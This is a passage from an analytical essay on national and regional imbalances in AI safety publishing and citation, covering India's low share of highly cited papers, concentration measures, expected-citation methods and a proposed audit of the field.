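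Most of the countries can exceed 10% because an article by authors in Boston and Beijing counts for both countries, and articles with no known affiliation count for no country. India, the clear exception, published almost as many safety articles as Germany but has well under half as many in the highly cited set. Its representation ratio, with its own safety articles as the baseline, is 0.43.

Several explanations other than neglect are possible. India's safety output grew by 1,481% from 2019 to 2024, so many of its articles are new and have had little time to collect citations. This helps explain why Indian articles average 13 citations and American articles average 48.1. But the age of the articles can't explain the rate of 4.3%, because ETO picks the top 10% separately for each year, so articles from 2024 are compared only with others from 2024.

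Chance can't explain India's low rate either, because with 2,327 articles, random variation would move the rate by less than one percentage point in either direction. Missing affiliations are also an unlikely cause. For India's rate to reach 10%, the database would have to be missing affiliations for 147 highly cited Indian articles, more than the 100 it has recorded, but none for less-cited ones. Restricting the data to English probably matters more for China. Articles published only in Chinese would rarely reach the top 10% of a mostly English database, so leaving them out makes China's rate look better.

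Differences in topic and venue are a stronger explanation. Suppose 80% of Indian safety articles appear in minor venues where 2% of all articles become highly cited, and the other 20% appear in leading venues where 14% do. Then 4.4% of Indian articles would become highly cited, even if readers treated them the same as other articles in the same venues. ETO's tables don't break down each country's articles by venue or topic, so nobody can use them to test this explanation. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* says that its definition of AI safety is "very broad" and that the model that sorts the articles makes mistakes. Indian and American articles classed as AI safety may therefore be about quite different subjects.

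India's rate is also low in AI research as a whole, at 6.1%, so most of its disadvantage seems to come from something that affects its AI research generally rather than from safety researchers' habits. There may also be a smaller disadvantage specific to safety.

ETO's figures can also change a lot between editions. In the previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, American authors appeared on 30% of safety articles and 44% of the highly cited ones. One year later the figures were 21% and 30%. The two periods share five years, so the research can't have changed that much. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate affiliation data and an expanded classification of research fields, which are more likely to explain the drop. India's 4.3% could also change in the next revision.

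### "Global South" with and without China

China's articles are highly cited about as often as American ones, so the result for the Global South depends heavily on whether China is included. India and China together have 1,016 highly cited articles out of 9,099, or 11.2%, slightly above the 10% benchmark, while India alone is far below it.

The Global South's share of highly cited safety articles also depends on whether Singapore is included. Singapore has 165 such articles, more than India. It isn't among the ten largest producers, so it can't have published more than Japan's 931 safety articles, which means at least 17.7% of its articles are highly cited. The leading ten countries alone could give the Global South up to 21% of highly cited safety articles if China and Singapore are both included, but 2%, all from India, if neither is.

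No African or Latin American country is in the top ten for either measure, so each has fewer than 932 safety articles and fewer than 100 highly cited ones. We can't infer their rates from this. A single figure for the Global South would mostly describe China or India and could hide the situation in Nigeria or Peru.

### Concentration

Other measures ask how unevenly countries share the total. The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, is 0 when every country has the same number of papers and close to 1 when one country has nearly all of them:

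Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of papers from country i, n is the number of countries and x̄ is the average number of papers per country. Shrestha and colleagues found a Gini of 0.78 for first-authored papers on AI bias, counting only the 52 countries with at least one paper. If they had counted all of the roughly 195 countries, including those with no papers, the Gini would be about 0.94. Comparing two such figures therefore requires checking whether each team counted countries with no papers.

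Entropy is an alternative that is easier to interpret after one more step:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number of countries = e^entropy

Here pᵢ is country i's share of the papers. If ten countries each have 10%, the effective number is ten. If one has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, it is about 1.6. Countries with no papers do not change the result.

Neither the Gini nor the entropy shows which countries publish the most. Both would stay the same if India and the United States exchanged their numbers of papers. Low concentration is also not always a sensible target. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) calculated how each of the ten leading countries in natural language processing divided its citations among countries. It found that the average Gini fell from 0.60 in 2000 to 0.39 in 2021, and projected that it could reach zero in about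 39 years. But a Gini of zero would require authors to cite every country equally, however much it had published.

Other figures from Rungta and colleagues worsened. The gap in average citations per paper between the most and least cited of the ten countries grew from 6.3 to 15.1, partly because citations accumulate over time. Collaboration also became more selective, with the Gini coefficient for partner regions rising from 0.37 to 0.53 for Africa and from 0.41 to 0.61 for South America.

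### Expected citations

Some journals already print a simple representation ratio for gender. A statement in Hoddinott, Henry and Grahn's *Experience-driven Predictability Does Not Influence Neural Entrainment to the Beat* reports that women were both first and last authors on 15.9% of the papers in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* from 2010 to 2021, but on only 8.5% of the articles that those papers cited. The ratio is 0.53. Some of the cited articles, however, came from earlier years when fewer women worked in the field. A fairer comparison would use the citations a group should expect given the age and type of its papers:

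gap = (observed citations − expected citations) / expected citations

Dworkin, Linn and colleagues (2020), in *The extent and drivers of gender imbalance in neuroscience reference lists*, developed a careful version of this measure. They collected 61,416 articles published in five leading neuroscience journals since 1995 and analysed 303,886 citations made between 2009 and 2018. They excluded self-citations.

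They started by assuming that authors chose references at random from everything the five journals had already published. They then replaced this with a better expectation. For each cited paper, a statistical model estimated how likely a similar paper was to have men or women as its first and last authors. "Similar" meant alike in date, journal, number of authors, the authors' experience, and whether it was a review. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected citations:

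expected citations to a group = Σ (probability that a paper similar to each cited paper comes from the group)

For example, if someone cites three papers, and women lead 10% of the papers similar to the first, 20% of those similar to the second and 30% of those similar to the third, the expected number of citations to papers led by women is 0.6.

| First and last authors | Share of citations | Gap, random choice | Gap, similar papers |
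|---|---|---|---|
| Man and man | 61.7% | +11.6% | +5.2% |
| Woman and man | 23.6% | −10.1% | −6.7% |
| Man and woman | 9.0% | −12.5% | −4.6% |
| Woman and woman | 5.8% | −30.2% | −13.9% |

More than half of the citation gap for papers led by two women disappears when they are compared with similar papers. Dworkin and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the rest by randomly reassigning the gender labels 10,000 times, using the model's probabilities and leaving the citation network intact. The remaining 13.9% was too large to be explained by chance, but the −4.6% for papers with a man as first author and a woman as last author could easily have arisen that way.

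They also found that teams with men as first and last authors cited papers led by two women 23.4% less than expected, while teams with at least one woman in those positions cited them only 4.2% less. Part of the difference arose because men's professional networks contained more men. The typical team led by two men gave other such teams 5.5 percentage points more of its citations than expected. The excess was still 3.5 points for a team whose network had the same gender mix as the field.

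By the same formula, India's gap in highly cited safety articles is (100 − 233) / 233, or −57%. That figure adjusts for year of publication but not for venue, topic or authors' experience, so it is closer to Dworkin and colleagues' random-choice figures than to their matched ones. Better matching could shrink the gap a great deal or leave it in place, and no published study seems to have done this calculation for countries in AI safety.

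Matching can hide bias, however. If reviewers at leading conferences unfairly reject papers from Lagos, those papers end up in minor venues, and a comparison within minor venues won't show the bias. Adjusting for personal networks can have the same effect. *Citation proximus* (2025) found that a shared author was the best predictor of a citation, followed by similarity of content, and that social closeness mattered many times more than the cited author's prestige. Adjusting for co-authorship removes a real source of difference, but that source may be what keeps outsiders uncited. It is better to publish the gap before and after each adjustment.

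### Comparing countries

Rungta and colleagues come closest to a study of this kind for a field near AI safety. They analyzed more than 70,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on natural language processing. Authors in North America and Western Europe wrote 65% of them, while authors in Africa, South America and South-East Asia together wrote 3.7%.

They then compared papers from the ten leading countries within each venue. The median American paper had more citations than the venue's median in all 13 venues they checked, while the median Chinese and Indian papers had fewer. The gap remained among papers on the same subject. For instance, the median American paper on sentiment analysis, which detects opinions in text, had seven citations, and the median Chinese paper had four.

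Rungta and colleagues provide good evidence that venue alone does not explain the citation gap, at least in natural language processing. But they checked venue and subject separately, and neither comparison held the papers' ages constant. China's output is relatively recent, so some of its papers had less time to attract citations. Their method also can't show whether the papers were equally good.

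A method called citational lensing compares citations with what papers are about. Its developers applied it to nearly 20 million papers from 1980 to 2012 in almost 150 fields. A language model estimated how strongly the words and phrases in each field were associated with each country, and the researchers calculated how much information would be lost if one country's vocabulary stood in for another's:

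information lost = Σ pᵢ(w) × ln [pᵢ(w) / pⱼ(w)]

The sum runs over every word or phrase w, and pᵢ(w) is its share of country i's vocabulary. A small loss means that the two countries study similar things. The researchers then compared similarity with citations for every pair of countries:

distortion = standardised citations − standardised similarity

Both terms are measured in standard deviations from the average pair, so a positive result means more citations than the content would predict. The United States received the largest surplus. Scientifically leading countries gained over time and other countries lost, with the widest gap in the physical and mathematical sciences. China received fewer citations than its content predicted in the 1980s and more in the 2000s.

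Most countries in Africa, the Middle East and South America had distortion scores near zero in 2012, but this may not mean they were treated fairly. A country also scores near zero if others rarely cite it and rarely study the same things. A distinctive literature on, say, AI in informal credit markets could therefore go almost unread without producing much distortion.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, reached a different conclusion about China. Using 39.35 million publications from 2000 to 2022, they looked for bias, defined as "an unjustified direct causal effect" of a country, and adjusted for distance and for how strongly each city attracts collaborations or citations. After these adjustments, other countries still cited China less than expected, although the shortfall had narrowed. Citational lensing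 bases expected citations on the content of papers, while Wu and colleagues base them on cities and distances, so anyone who reports that a country is "under-cited" should state the baseline they used.

Wu and colleagues also followed 8,179 researchers who had moved abroad once. After moving, these researchers collaborated much more with people in their new country, but the countries that cited them changed only slightly. This might suggest that an author's address matters little for citations, but the result may not hold for someone moving from Kampala to London, because the most common countries of origin were the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Canada and Italy.

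Leading countries may also collect most citations mainly because they have most of the authors, rather than because of prejudice against other countries. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated a research community with language-model agents and hid the authors' countries in some runs. Hiding them did not spread citations more evenly, and papers from leading countries had no advantage over papers with similar content from other countries. This is only weak evidence, because simulated researchers may lack the loyalties and prejudices of real ones.

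Gates, Gao and Mane (2024), in *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas*, object to dividing the world into a centre and a periphery. They argue that scientific recognition is splitting along regional and cultural lines. A Brazilian paper might be well known in Latin America but unknown in California, and a worldwide average would not show this.

### Errors in the data

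All these country studies rely on authors' affiliations, so they miss people like the Latin American researchers who joined laboratories in the North. They would also count a British researcher on a two-year post in Nairobi as Kenyan. Tracing where each author first studied or published would help, although it wouldn't establish nationality. Affiliations do accurately measure how much research each country hosts.

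Names are a poor substitute for data on where authors are based. A Nigerian in Lagos and a British citizen with Nigerian parents may have the same surname, so a count of names would probably measure ethnicity more than location. Even for gender, which is easier to infer from names, Dworkin and colleagues could classify both lead authors on only 88% of papers. When they checked 200 authors by hand, the software had correctly classified 96% of those whose gender they could establish.

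Software also makes mistakes when it reads affiliations. Rungta and colleagues checked 1,000 papers and found that their program had identified exactly the right countries for 84.5% of them. For most of the others, it had missed a country or found none. It found no country for 14,818 papers, about a fifth of the full dataset.

Databases leave out research from some places more than others. *Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex* describes Web of Science and Scopus, two major commercial databases, as largely biased towards English. *Coverage and metadata availability of African publications in OpenAlex* cites a finding by Asubiaro and colleagues that journals from sub-Saharan Africa were the most under-represented in both. OpenAlex, a free alternative, includes more African publications but has weaker data on their affiliations and references. SUB Göttingen's *Decreasing affiliation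 metadata coverage in OpenAlex* reports that some records name authors but have lost their affiliations, so a country's apparent output can fall because the database has changed.

Missing references are an even more direct problem for citation studies. In *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata*, Zhou, Liang and Acuna (2026) found that 57% of articles from the Global South with below-median institutional prestige and journal impact had no references in the open data. The citations in those articles go uncounted, so researchers in the Global South may be citing one another more than the data suggests.

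Shrestha and colleagues admit that they can't fully separate gaps in their databases from a real shortage of papers. They think broader coverage would reduce the imbalance without reversing it. This seems likely for AI bias, where almost half the papers have American first authors, but it is less certain for small differences between countries.

### What shares leave out

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that theories of justice focus too much on how society distributes goods. She wanted them to also consider domination, meaning institutional limits on people's power to decide for themselves, and oppression, meaning institutional limits on their power to develop themselves. She listed five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. *Five Faces of Citational Injustice*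 (Popowich, 2026) applies her argument to academic citation. Popowich thinks that treating citations as goods to distribute more evenly leaves the structures behind them in place, and that universities can easily adopt this approach without changing much.

Chan and colleagues' concern about company laboratories abroad applies here. An American company's laboratories could give India and Kenya their full share of safety papers and citations, making the representation ratios perfect, but the researchers would have little control if headquarters still made the decisions. Cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group's perspective passes for everyone's, could also continue if the new authors had to frame every risk as the company does. *Epistemic injustice in global health knowledge creation* (2026) found that Northern countries had 61.7% of author affiliations across 222 articles, and it warns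 that adding authors may not be enough if people still give them less credibility.

Young objected to treating distribution as the only component of justice, and the argument shows that equal shares don't prove justice. Shares are still useful, because a country with almost no authors will probably have little say over the field's agenda, and researchers can easily measure a low share. Domination is harder to measure than authorship, and critics who rely on it alone risk making a claim that no result could contradict. Researchers can reduce that risk by asking specific questions about power, such as who can stop a paper from being published.

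### An audit for AI safety

An audit could separate under-production, exclusion by topic and under-citation by following a region's share through several stages. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Region's share | Divided by the previous stage | What a low ratio suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 10% | | |
| Safety papers, wide definition | 6% | 0.60 | Under-production |
| Safety papers, narrow definition | 3% | 0.50 | Exclusion by topic |
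| Expected citations | 2% | 0.67 | Newer papers or less prominent venues |
| Actual citations | 1.5% | 0.75 | Under-citation |

Multiplying the ratios gives 0.15, which equals the region's share of citations divided by its share of AI papers. In this example, under-citation is the smallest of the problems, and persuading authors to cite more fairly would leave most of the imbalance in place.

The auditors should publish their country groups in advance and report results for China and Singapore separately. They should collect conference papers, preprints, company reports, forum posts and regional journals, including work in languages other than English. To avoid missing data, they should take affiliations and references from the papers themselves. Their main method should be to divide credit for each paper among its authors, with first-author counts as a check.

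To measure exclusion by topic, two groups of coders would apply a wide and a narrow definition of safety without seeing the authors' names or countries. Some coders should come from the regions under study. They would need to read whole papers, since a paper's setting may not appear in its abstract, and record which communities each paper discusses. This record matters because Silva and Oduro found that no paper on narrowly defined safety named Black communities. If the narrow definition excludes half the region's papers but only a tenth of everyone else's, it accounts for much of the region's under-representation, whether or not the definition is justified.

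To measure under-citation, the auditors would follow Dworkin and colleagues. They would match each cited paper with others of the same month, topic, format and team size, exclude self-citations, and calculate the gap separately for citing authors in each region. They would do this both with and without adjustments for venue and personal networks. Even a large remaining gap could reflect differences in quality that the matching missed. To test for prejudice directly, the auditors could give researchers abstracts with randomly assigned affiliations, the same test proposed for language models.

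If a country has only 20 safety papers, there is a 12% chance that none will reach the top 10% even if readers treat them fairly. For countries with so few papers, the auditors would learn more from interviews and from records of rejected papers, grant applications and visa refusals. These records would also help explain why a country produces so few papers, because a count of published papers doesn't show whether people chose another subject or tried to work on safety and could not.

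To take account of Young's objection, the auditors could sample papers at random and send their authors a short questionnaire about who proposed the research question, who controlled the budget and who could have prevented publication. The authors should be able to respond without their employers seeing the answers.
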